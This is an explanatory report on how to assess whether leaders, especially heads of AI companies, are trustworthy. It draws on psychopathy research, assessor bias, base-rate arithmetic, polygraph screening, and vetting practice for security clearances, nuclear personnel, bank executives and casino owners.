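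The correlation of −0.71 is suspiciously strong. Babiak based his scores partly on meetings with each person's boss, peers and subordinates, so he may have heard the same grievances that colleagues wrote on the rating forms. It is also a correlation between people's rankings, and most of the group scored between 0 and 3, so it depends a lot on small differences between people with hardly any psychopathic traits. However, the nine highest scorers did get worse ratings than the rest on everything except communication.

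The companies' forms grouped integrity with decision making and problem solving under leadership skills, and ratings in that category had no connection with psychopathy. The strengths and weaknesses of people who scored high on psychopathy may have canceled out. A company that wants to know whether colleagues think someone is honest has to ask about honesty separately.

Acting on such information can be risky. During the study, companies put two high scorers on probation, and both began legal action against their employers.

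### Assessors who have a client

Hiring a professional to judge an executive introduces a different bias, in favor of the client. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The experts' scores tended to favor the side they thought had hired them, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a prosecution expert would give a higher score than a defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if neither were biased.

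The bias was stronger on the psychopathy checklist than on a more structured tool that requires less judgment, according to Palo Alto University. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the two sides' scores differed by about three points on average, and by more than six in nearly a third of pairings. Most of the experts probably didn't notice their bias, since, as Murrie told the magazine, "nobody thinks they're the hired gun".

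The experts in this experiment had little to gain from pleasing their supposed client. A consulting firm assessing a founder for a board the founder helped choose would have more to lose, including future work. As a precaution, one person can gather the evidence and remove the names, and another, who doesn't know who is paying, can do the scoring. This won't fully hide the identity of famous executives, whose careers are easy to recognize. It also helps to have the assessor count specific acts, such as false statements to the board, because a general grade for remorse or sincerity leaves more room for bias.

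### Tests that nobody can fake

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, hoped to avoid most of these problems with tests that nobody can manipulate. They call people "malevolent" if they have very high levels of dark traits, including sadism. They argue that such people have caused some of the worst events in history and could do lasting harm if they controlled advanced AI. A reliable test could help keep them out of positions such as head of government or chief executive.

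Experienced politicians have badly misjudged dictators. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Winston Churchill said Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but he didn't think he was wrong about Stalin himself. Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann concede that politicians may say such things for diplomatic reasons.

Many other people did suspect these men. But a private suspicion is easy to dismiss as slander and may be dangerous to voice. Althaus and Baumann argue that a widely trusted test would turn the suspicion into common knowledge, so everyone would know it and know that everyone else knew it too. This may be the best argument for such a test, because people who are afraid to oppose a leader alone may be willing to do so together.

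Finding a suitable test is the difficult part. Althaus and Baumann think ratings by former associates are harder to manipulate than questionnaires, but that a malevolent person could still charm, deceive or bribe the raters. Tests that infer personality from how people perform on a task seem to have low validity. Althaus and Baumann are more hopeful about physiological measures, such as recording someone's brain activity while they watch others in pain.

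Psychopaths differ physiologically from other people in some ways. In *Emotion in the Criminal Psychopath* (1993), Christopher Patrick, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang startled 54 imprisoned sex offenders with bursts of noise while showing them pictures. People usually blink harder at a sudden noise when they are looking at something unpleasant, but the psychopathic prisoners did not. Researchers have since looked for similar differences in pupil size and brain activity.

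A difference between groups of prisoners does not show that a test can judge an individual executive. To build such a test, researchers also need people already known to be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann point out that people diagnosed with psychopathy are probably unlike those who have avoided detection, so a test based on diagnosed people might miss the most dangerous ones.

Supporters of the idea have since argued that even a weak test would be better than none. A board could treat the result as one piece of information, and smaller organizations could try it first. An expensive test might also be worthwhile when only a few dozen people hold the posts that matter.

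Critics reply that harder-to-fake measures are usually much noisier. How much this matters depends on how many people would fake an easier test. Suppose a questionnaire would flag 6 of 10 untrustworthy executives if they all answered honestly, while a physiological test flags 3 of 10 whatever they do, and both produce equally many false alarms. The questionnaire is better only if fewer than half of the untrustworthy executives fake their answers. That may be true of volunteers in an anonymous study, but probably not of people trying to keep control of a company, so the physiological test could still be the better way to assess them. It is unknown whether any physiological test could flag even 3 in 10 untrustworthy executives.

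Some objections would remain even with better technology. Governments could use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths. Using brain scans also means judging people for traits they can't change, whatever they have done. Some employers use intrusive methods such as the polygraph to screen people for secret work, but a founder who controls most of a company's votes can refuse to be tested.

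Some police forces test conduct directly by staging situations that officers can't distinguish from real ones, such as a stranger handing in a wallet full of cash. Charm doesn't help an officer pass, because the test is whether the cash goes missing. But staging a realistic chance for a chief executive to hide a dangerous result from her board would be difficult, and it would require deceiving the company.

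Researchers have made little visible progress toward a test that nobody can fake. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a page by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, mentions very little work on the subject. Psychologists have developed several psychopathy questionnaires for use in business, including Babiak and Hare's B-Scan. In some versions, colleagues answer instead of the executive, but charm and fear can still distort their answers. The 2025 research on empathy and lie detection improves the understanding of manipulative people but doesn't offer a test they couldn't fake.

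### Dangerous people who would pass

Even a test that nobody could fake might measure the wrong thing. Eight items on the psychopathy checklist cover charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, shallow emotions, and a lack of remorse, empathy and responsibility. Someone with the maximum score on all eight and zero on the rest would get 16 points out of 40, which is below the average score for male offenders and well below the threshold of 30 for psychopathy. The other items include impulsivity, juvenile delinquency and a parasitic lifestyle. Althaus and Baumann suspect that people who are cold and deceitful but have good self-control are the most dangerous, and the total score is a poor way to find them.

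The dark traits also differ in their effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples totaling nearly 44,000 people. Misconduct at work was more common among people who scored high on any of the three traits, but only Machiavellianism and psychopathy were consistently linked to poorer job performance. A single score for "darkness" would hide this difference.

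Some dangerous leaders have no unusual dark traits. A chief executive might sincerely believe that only her company can be trusted with very powerful AI, and keep taking more control because she thinks everyone will benefit. Another might be kind and honest but reckless.

Althaus and Baumann accept that extremist ideologies have probably affected history more than leaders' personalities have, but argue that people with dark traits are more attracted to such ideologies and that leaders have a lot of freedom in interpreting them. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. This is a fair argument for paying attention to personality, but it doesn't help identify a sincere fanatic.

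Assessing honesty would help more with fanatical or reckless leaders than testing for malevolence. A chief executive who tells her directors what she is doing at least gives them a chance to stop her. One who thinks her cause justifies deceiving them is more dangerous. An assessor can ask former colleagues whether a leader has ever misled people for what she considered a good reason, and whether she later told those people the truth.

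## Rare misconduct, false alarms and missed cases

The sixth premise is that the assessment's mistakes do less harm than the assessment prevents. The number of mistakes depends on the assessment's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of the people assessed who are untrustworthy. Trustworthiness is a matter of degree, but the arithmetic is simpler if everyone counts as either trustworthy or untrustworthy.

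### Base rates

Suppose an assessment flags 80% of untrustworthy people and clears 90% of trustworthy ones. If one person in twenty is untrustworthy, the expected result for 1,000 people is:

| | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged people, about 30%, are untrustworthy. If one person in five is untrustworthy, the same assessment flags 160 untrustworthy people and 80 trustworthy ones, so about 67% of its flags are right.

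Bayes' rule gives the same answers when written in terms of odds. An untrustworthy person is eight times as likely as a trustworthy one to be flagged (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is untrustworthy by eight. If one person in twenty is untrustworthy, the odds rise from 1 to 19 before a flag to 8 to 19 after it, which is a probability of about 30%. If one in five is untrustworthy, they rise from 1 to 4 to 8 to 4, or about 67%.

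Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test should produce more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. When one person in twenty is untrustworthy, this assessment fails that standard, because it is right 89.5% of the time and calling everybody trustworthy would be right 95% of the time. But that comparison treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are.

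Few assessments are accurate enough to catch 80% of the people they are meant to detect and clear 90% of the rest. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) compares tests by the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. Catching 80% and clearing 90% takes a gap of about 2.1. Common diagnostic tests have gaps of 1 to 2, and an aptitude test that the US Navy used to predict job success had a gap of 0.6 to 0.8. A character rating with a validity of 0.3, the working figure for ratings of ordinary people, has a gap of about 0.6.

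| Assessment | Untrustworthy people flagged | Trustworthy people flagged | Flags that are right, 1 in 20 untrustworthy | Flags that are right, 1 in 5 untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2.1 | 80% | 10% | 30% | 67% |
| Gap of 0.6, strict about evidence | 25% | 10% | 12% | 38% |
| Gap of 0.6, flags on weak evidence | 80% | 60% | 7% | 25% |

Passing the weaker assessment is only slight evidence that someone is trustworthy. If the assessment is strict about evidence and one person in twenty is untrustworthy, a pass lowers the chance that someone is untrustworthy from 5% to about 4%.

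### Polygraph screening

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and several government agencies use it to screen staff. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than any real polygraph was likely to be.

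| Aim of the test | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 41 |

Catching eight of the ten spies therefore means flagging about 200 loyal employees for each spy caught, mainly because spies are so rare. The National Research Council calculated that with a less accurate test, set to catch half of the guilty, 81% of the people flagged would be guilty if half of those tested were guilty, but only 0.4% would be if one in 1,000 were guilty.

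The council concluded that agencies should use a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one, but the polygraph had no such follow-up. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years.

Passing results caused problems too. The council found that many security officials considered anyone who passed to be cleared. It thought Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have gone undetected for most of that time even if he had taken three such tests.

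*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the later research on a common polygraph method and found that the council's main conclusions still stood.

The US government still uses the polygraph, including on senior people. Loving (2026) reported in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* that investigators tested about 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff in August 2026 to find out who had leaked information to journalists. CBS News reported in *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* that the wider leak investigation reached some of the highest-ranking officials in the military. The polygraph is better suited to leak investigations than to routine screening, because investigators can ask about particular events and somebody presumably did leak.

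Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the Pentagon has also worked on AI tools that estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. The agency that vets security clearances says its current polygraph project doesn't use large language models or analyze voices and facial expressions. Critics told Sternstein that such tools lack scientific support and would compound errors. Most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate tool would be loyal if spies were as rare as in the council's example.

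### A dozen leaders instead of 10,000 employees

An assessor of AI leaders might compare a dozen people. If one in twenty is untrustworthy, the 80%/90% assessment would flag one or two of the dozen, and on average about one of those flags would be wrong. A board can easily investigate two executives in depth, which would be impossible with 1,606 employees.

A second assessment helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose a separate, equally accurate team uses different informants and documents to examine everyone the first team flagged. A second flag again multiplies the odds that a person is untrustworthy by eight, from 8:19 to 64:19, so about 77% of people with two flags are untrustworthy. However, only 64% of untrustworthy people would get both flags. If the two teams' informants heard the same rumor, the second flag adds much less evidence.

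Nobody knows what share of AI leaders are untrustworthy, and the answer depends on what counts as untrustworthy. The National Research Council noted that careless disclosure of secrets is probably far more common than espionage. Similarly, many executives have probably misled a board at some point, but far fewer would hide evidence that a model was dangerous.

Specific accusations also change the starting odds. A leader whose former colleagues have testified under oath that he or she was dishonest is more like a suspect in an investigation than an employee in a routine screening. But an assessor who raises the starting odds because of several colleagues' testimony can't count the same colleagues' low ratings as new evidence. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) warn in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that including the same information twice artificially doubles its effect.

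### When a flag is worth acting on

Let p be the probability that a leader is untrustworthy. Let M be the harm that acting against her would prevent if she is, and F the harm that it would do if she isn't. Acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of M to F matters:

| Harm of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
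|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

Doctors use the same formula. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

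Suppose one leader in twenty is untrustworthy. With the assessment that flags 80% of untrustworthy leaders and clears 90% of trustworthy ones, acting on a flag is worthwhile if a missed case is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. With the strict form of the weaker assessment, a missed case has to be more than about 7.7 times as bad.

The ratio depends on how the board responds to a flag. Asking a trustworthy executive for her emails to the board takes some of her time and slightly injures her dignity, whereas dismissing her could end her career and disrupt the company. M should include only the harm that the chosen action would prevent, and a few extra questions may prevent little. Swets and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds when several responses are possible. A board might ask for documents at 5%, have someone verify her reports at 20% and consider dismissal only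 at 50%.

Choosing the ratio is a value judgment, as Scurich and colleagues stress. The National Research Council advised against a formal cost-benefit calculation for polygraph screening, because the estimates were weak and reasonable people disagreed about what mattered most. The formula still reveals what a decision assumes. A board should agree on the ratio before it sees any names, or its members will be tempted to pick one that protects their friends.

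### Whether high stakes justify a low threshold

A dishonest person in control of very powerful AI might harm millions of people, while a false alarm mostly harms one executive and her company. If the first harm is thousands of times greater than the second, the formula seems to justify acting on the slightest suspicion.

But at a ratio that high, the assessment can't change the board's decision. When one leader in twenty is untrustworthy, about 1.2% of those who pass the 80%/90% assessment are untrustworthy. If a missed case is more than about 86 times as bad as a false alarm, the board should act even against people who pass. The result changes the decision only when the ratio is between about 2.4 and 86, or between about 7.7 and 23 for the weaker assessment.

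Doctors have a similar rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) recommends a test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

These ranges are somewhat too narrow because they reduce the assessment to pass or fail. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a graded test this way makes testing look less useful than it is. An exceptionally good or bad score could still change the decision. But someone who puts the ratio in the thousands has a better argument for limiting what any leader can do than for assessing leaders.

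Removing a leader also means choosing another. If H is the harm an untrustworthy leader would do, b the probability that the replacement is untrustworthy, and C the cost of the change, then removal is worthwhile only when

p > b + C/H

As the stakes rise, C/H shrinks toward zero but b stays the same, so it never makes sense to replace a leader with someone equally doubtful. Suppose a board replaced 100 leaders whom the 80%/90% assessment had flagged. It would remove about 30 untrustworthy people and 70 trustworthy ones. If it picked replacements at random from a group in which one in twenty is untrustworthy, it would end up with about 5 untrustworthy leaders instead of 30. But if one in three possible successors were untrustworthy, it would end up with about 33, slightly more than before. The board should therefore assess the likely successors at the same time as the current leader.

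The 70 trustworthy people would have a legitimate complaint, and a lower threshold would make it stronger. At 1%, a board could dismiss somebody who is 99% likely to be honest. Losing the job may be a reasonable thing to ask of them, since nobody has a right to run an AI company and dismissal is not a criminal punishment, but a public reputation for dishonesty lasts long afterward. That lasting harm and the legal risk are both good reasons to keep flags confidential while someone checks them.

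A colleague who wants the top job, or a competitor who wants the company's staff, could also exploit the flag by encouraging false complaints. If one in twenty leaders is untrustworthy, and false complaints led to flags for a tenth of the trustworthy leaders who would otherwise have passed, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 30% to 18%. A low threshold makes this easier because less false evidence is needed to trigger a flag. High stakes also give untrustworthy leaders more reason to defeat the assessment, as the National Research Council pointed out about spies and the polygraph.

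High stakes are therefore a strong reason to question a leader on weak evidence, because questions do little harm to an honest leader, but a much weaker reason to remove a leader on such evidence.

### Why a handful of leaders can't validate an assessment

All these calculations depend on knowing how accurate the assessment is, which can't be established from data on AI leaders. If one leader in twenty is untrustworthy, a group of twelve has about a 54% chance of containing no untrustworthy leaders, and the assessment's detection rate then couldn't be measured. If the group contained two and the assessment caught both, that would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 16% to 100%.

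To estimate a detection rate of 80% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 60 untrustworthy leaders. If one leader in twenty is untrustworthy, they would have to assess about 1,200 leaders and then find out how all of them behaved. Recording hundreds of acts by each of a dozen leaders would measure those leaders better, but the sample would still be only a dozen leaders.

Acting on the results also makes some of them impossible to check. If a board dismisses an executive after an assessment flags her, nobody learns whether she would have deceived the board.

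Even large organizations have struggled to validate their screening. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate the polygraph's accuracy tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Only one field study, which was flawed, dealt directly with screening job applicants. Scurich and colleagues had no data from which to estimate the accuracy of the risk scores that US airport security gives passengers.

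The best substitute would be to test the same procedure on a larger group with similar jobs, such as chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies. Researchers could seal the assessments and compare them years later with fraud findings and corrected accounts. Someone would still have to argue that the results apply to AI companies.

A faster method is to start with known cases. Researchers could collect records written before 100 executives committed fraud, mix them with records of 100 similar executives who apparently didn't, and ask assessors to tell them apart. Hiding the identities of famous executives would be difficult. Because half the group is guilty, the results would look too good without a correction. An assessment that catches 80% of untrustworthy people and clears 90% of trustworthy ones would be right about 89% of the people it flagged in such a study, but only 30%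 where one in twenty is untrustworthy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains how to adjust for this kind of sampling in medical research.

Two teams could also assess the same leaders without seeing each other's work. If they disagree a lot, at least one is inaccurate, though agreement wouldn't prove that either is right.

In the 1970 paper *Man vs Model of Man*, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg proposed a method for when outcomes and base rates are unknown, which was to derive a formula from a judge's past ratings and use it in place of the judge. The formula weighs the same evidence the same way every time, which removes the judge's inconsistency but keeps any consistent prejudice. An assessor of AI leaders would first need to rate many other cases, since a dozen are too few to produce a formula.

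A board can also rely on direct evidence of misconduct, such as an email showing that an executive knew a safety test had failed on the day she told the directors it had passed. The board can use that email without knowing how often character assessments are right. It proves only one deception, and her future behavior remains uncertain, but it is much stronger grounds for acting against her than a low assessment score. A flag that leads someone to look for such evidence is useful even if most flags are wrong.

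## How other fields vet people for positions of trust

Governments have vetted people for decades without waiting for proof that their methods are accurate. US agencies vet people who handle secrets or nuclear weapons, financial regulators vet people who run banks, and Nevada vets casino owners. All rely mainly on records of what a person has done. They can also reject applicants, who therefore have a strong reason to cooperate.

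### Security clearances

A US security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information. About 5.4 million people were eligible for classified information or sensitive government posts in October 2022, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

Adjudicators, the officials who decide each case, all use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The 13 guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence, debt, drugs, crime, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. Each lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that can excuse them. The first guideline covers allegiance to the United States, for which, according to the text, there is "no positive test", only negative indicators. In practice, adjudicators look for reasons to distrust applicants and approve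 them if they find none.

Adjudicators must consider the "whole person", meaning all reliable information about someone, favorable and unfavorable. They weigh each piece of bad conduct by nine factors, including how serious and recent it was, how old the person was, why they did it and whether they have changed. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. In the earlier formula for acting on a flag, this rule amounts to counting a missed spy as far worse than a wrongly rejected employee.

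The guidelines don't apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or the federal judges a president appoints. These are many of the most powerful people in government, and they answer to voters or the Senate instead.

Applicants for a security clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, foreign relatives, debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators check the answers against police, court and credit records. For a top-secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and the applicant's neighbors, coworkers and other acquaintances. The applicant names some of these people, but investigators are supposed to find others themselves, which reduces the bias from interviewing only the applicant's friends.

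The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does most of this work and bills other agencies for it. DCSA (2025) set these prices for the year from October 2026:

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Top-secret investigation | $5,890 |
| The same, with a decision, for the Defense Department | $6,240 |
| Secret investigation | $455 |
| One extra interview with an acquaintance | $424 |
| Search of public online material | $280 |
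| Continuous vetting, per year | from $83.40 |

People with clearances used to undergo a full reinvestigation every few years. Continuous vetting, which consists mainly of automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, has largely replaced these reinvestigations, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. DCSA's *Agency News* announced a further change for contractors in May 2026. They now fill in a questionnaire every five years instead, as *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* explains. In late 2025 the automated checks produced about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per 100 people each quarter. Five years of continuous vetting costs about as much as one extra interview.

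In an earlier study, the research organization RAND expected automated checks to be cheaper and less invasive because they don't involve interviews. These checks can report an arrest within days, but without interviews they miss problems a colleague might describe, such as someone lying to her boss.

### Who gets refused a clearance

Published refusal rates vary so much that they are a poor measure of how strict the vetting is. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, the CIA denied 8.5% of initial applications and the State Department 0.1%. But the State Department and the FBI may drop unsuitable applicants earlier, and those cases don't count as denials.

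There is no clear national rate for security clearance denials and revocations. Jones calculated in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* that the Defense Department's main adjudication office issued denials or revocations in 0.22% of its cases in fiscal 2021, but those cases included other kinds of vetting as well as clearances.

The reasons for refusal are more revealing. Jones found a breakdown of 486 denials to defense contractors in 2017, some of which had several grounds:

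| Ground | Denials citing it |
|---|---|
| Finances | 378 |
| Personal conduct, including lying to investigators | 102 |
| Drug use | 66 |
| Criminal conduct | 63 |
| Foreign influence | 33 |
| Psychological conditions | 2 |

Between 2012 and 2018, the same Defense Department office took about 2.36 million actions and denied or revoked eligibility on psychological grounds alone in only 12 of them. People fail far more often because of their finances, the most common problem, which matters partly because a person with large debts may be easier to bribe. A billionaire founder would easily pass the financial part of the test, though his foreign investments might count against him.

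The questionnaire also works as a small test of honesty, because investigators can check many of the answers. In 165 of the 486 cases, the government had granted a temporary clearance before finishing its investigation. In 151 of those 165, the applicant had an undisclosed problem that the first checks had missed. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that denials over drug use in 2025 usually involved applicants who hadn't disclosed the use or who planned to continue it. A deliberate lie on the form is more direct evidence of dishonesty than a personality score.

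Applicants can appeal a refused security clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022) reports that a Defense Department office reviewed 462 appeals in 2021, and 127 of them (27%) ended with a clearance. Some of the original refusals in those 127 cases may still have been correct, since applicants may have paid off their debts in the meantime. The guidelines themselves don't give applicants a right to take the case to court.

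### Cleared people who spied or leaked

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses in that period, including leakers such as Edward Snowden. When they began, 138 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. The government had therefore judged 138 of them trustworthy before they betrayed it. This doesn't make clearances useless, because people with clearances are also the ones with secrets to pass on.

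Some people were already spies when they applied for positions of trust. Cuban intelligence trained Ana Montes in 1985 and gave her practice polygraph tests. She became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years. Cuba also recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He worked at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for 30 years.

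Others exploited the system's reliance on what people report about themselves. Benjamin Bishop, a defense contractor with a top-secret clearance, had to disclose his contacts with foreigners. He hid an affair with a Chinese student by changing her name on the form to a man's.

Colleagues sometimes see warning signs and don't report them. Jack Teixeira, an air guardsman with a top-secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. Supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, but an Air Force investigation found that some of them failed to report the full details to security officials.

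Known cases are too rare to show whether vetting is getting better. From 1990 to 2015, 37 of the people in Herbig's study began spying or leaking while they held a clearance, or about 1.4 a year. ODNI counted about 4.2 million people eligible for clearances in 2015. If the number was similar throughout, that is roughly one known case a year for every three million people. Even if a reform halved the rate, it would take about two decades to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. These figures also leave out spies who were never caught, and nobody knows how many there were.

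The government does not systematically measure whether vetting works. GAO found that officials use their data to assess progress only on speed, and that their overall goal, a trusted workforce, is too broad to measure progress against. More than 60% of the data GAO reviewed, including most of the figures on speed, were unreliable. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported that contractors have also asked for more data on continuous vetting, but that their main complaint was that unresolved alerts delay people who are moving to new jobs.

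### People who handle nuclear weapons

People who work with US nuclear weapons need a clearance, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2012) also requires their superiors to evaluate them continuously. A certifying official, usually a commander, decides whether they are reliable enough based on their security investigation, medical history and conduct. People in the program have to report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, such as heavy drinking or a new medication.

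The Department of Energy runs a similar program for some people who handle nuclear material or weapons at its own sites. It includes a yearly medical and psychological assessment, a supervisor's review, and random drug and alcohol tests. Someone who loses certification can ask for a hearing.

Removal from the military program is often reversible. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a person can apply to return once the reason for removal no longer exists, and the head of the military service or agency decides. This makes it easier to report a colleague with a drinking problem, because the report needn't end the colleague's career.

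Removal was once fairly common. According to Defense Department figures, the program permanently removed a few percent of its members each year from 1975 to 1990, amounting to thousands of people. The main reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence and disciplinary trouble. These rates are much higher than the department's recent rate for clearance cases, but they mostly reflect whether people were fit for duty that year, which is easier to observe than whether they would lie to a superior.

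There appears to be no published figure for the cost per person. Members need a background investigation, at the prices above, but most of the cost probably comes from the time of commanders and medical staff.

In the program's best-known failure, missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force revealed the cheating in January 2014 and eventually implicated about 90 officers, all of whom held jobs that required them to be certified as reliable. Many blamed pressure to get perfect scores, because promotion depended on test results.

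The cheating is consistent with Hartshorne and May's finding that children's honesty varied with the situation. The duty to report colleagues also failed, because so many of them were cheating or knew about it. GAO later found that the department had changed its reliability programs in response to that year's official reviews of the nuclear forces.

No American has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but this is weak evidence that the vetting works, because locks, codes and rules requiring two people to act together also help prevent unauthorized detonations.

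### Bank executives

Bank regulators assess people who are much more like the leaders of AI companies, and they explicitly assess honesty. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016, after a financial crisis for which regulators had punished very few senior bankers. A bank can't put anyone in a top post, such as chief executive or chair, until regulators agree that the person is "fit and proper". That means the person is honest, competent and financially sound, and has integrity and a good reputation. The bank itself must certify less senior staff every year if their jobs could let them do serious harm.

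The regime's most useful idea is the regulatory reference. A bank that wants to hire someone for one of these posts must ask all of the candidate's employers from the past six years for a reference. Former employers in the financial sector have to disclose any finding that the person was unfit, and any breach of the regulators' conduct rules that led to discipline. If they discover serious misconduct later, they have to update the reference.

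Unlike an ordinary job applicant, a banker can't leave out a former employer who thinks badly of her. The rules also prevent a bank from promising a departing executive that it will keep quiet. But a bank that lets someone resign before it finishes an investigation may have no finding to disclose.

Jes Staley's case shows how slowly a regulator's test of integrity can work on a chief executive. He took charge of Barclays in December 2015 and later tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2018 regulators fined him about £640,000 for this but did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

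In 2019 Barclays sent the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, a letter that Staley had approved. It said he had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Emails from his previous employer, JPMorgan, showed a much closer relationship, and in 2023 the FCA decided to ban him from senior posts and fine him £1.8 million. He appealed to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, which upheld the ban in June 2025 but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

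The regulators could act because they had a specific statement and old emails to check it against. But Staley had already left Barclays in 2021, so the ban came too late to protect the bank he had run.

Regulators rarely formally refuse a senior appointment at a bank. A bank that thinks the regulator may refuse usually withdraws the application, and banks drop some candidates before applying. Refusal counts therefore leave out most of the candidates the test screens out. The application fee is at most a few hundred pounds, though a bank's own checks and legal advice can cost far more.

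In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behavior. This is weak evidence, because the regulator was asking firms it supervises about its own rules. Nobody compared misconduct at these firms with misconduct at similar firms outside the regime.

In July 2025 the Treasury proposed halving the regime's burden on firms, partly by removing the yearly certification of less senior staff from legislation and giving regulators two months instead of three to decide on senior appointments. The FCA, however, has adopted a rule that makes serious bullying and harassment a breach of its conduct rules at about 37,000 financial firms other than banks from September 2026, so a reference can reveal how someone treats subordinates.

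The European Central Bank (ECB) vets the directors of the largest banks in the euro area. It considers their experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and whether the bank's board as a whole has the skills it needs. In judging reputation, it looks at criminal and regulatory proceedings, including unfinished ones. A rejected candidate can ask the ECB's internal review board to reconsider the decision and can challenge it in the EU's courts. Banks pay for this vetting through their annual supervisory fees.

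The European Central Bank has assessed thousands of appointments at banks since 2014. It seldom refuses one outright, partly because banks withdraw doubtful candidates. It can also approve someone on conditions, such as giving up another directorship.

Some countries used to let bank directors start work before their assessment was complete. A directive that EU countries had to apply from January 2026 requires large banks to submit candidates for chair and executive director at least 30 working days before they start. This matters because rejecting a candidate is much easier for a supervisor than removing a director who has already taken over.

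### Casino owners

Nevada's casino licensing system probably looks further into an applicant's past than any of the other systems, because organized crime once controlled many of the state's casinos. Owners, directors and senior executives need the state's approval, as does anyone who acquires more than 10% of the voting shares of a publicly traded casino company. The law requires them to have good character, honesty and integrity, and their past activities, reputation, habits and associates must not threaten the public interest.

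Applicants have to prove they meet this standard. They hand over tax returns, bank records and details of lawsuits, arrests and business partners, and sign a release that lets investigators ask almost anyone about them. The Gaming Control Board's agents then trace where the applicants' money came from and interview people who have dealt with them. The investigation can take a year or more.

The applicant pays for all this, including the agents' hours and travel, whether or not the application succeeds. A complicated case can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with under $6,000 for an investigation for a top-secret clearance, because someone with dozens of companies and foreign partners is much harder to investigate than a typical government employee.

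The Board recommends a decision, and the separate Nevada Gaming Commission makes it. An applicant who expects to lose can ask to withdraw, but the regulators can refuse the request and reject the application. State law treats a license as a privilege and does not allow applicants to challenge a rejection in court.

People have still found ways around the system. In 1976 Nevada refused a license to Frank Rosenthal, who was running several Las Vegas casinos for their official owner. He stayed on under other titles, including entertainment director, and officials spent years trying to remove him. Any fitness test that applies to job titles has this weakness, because someone can have the power without the title.

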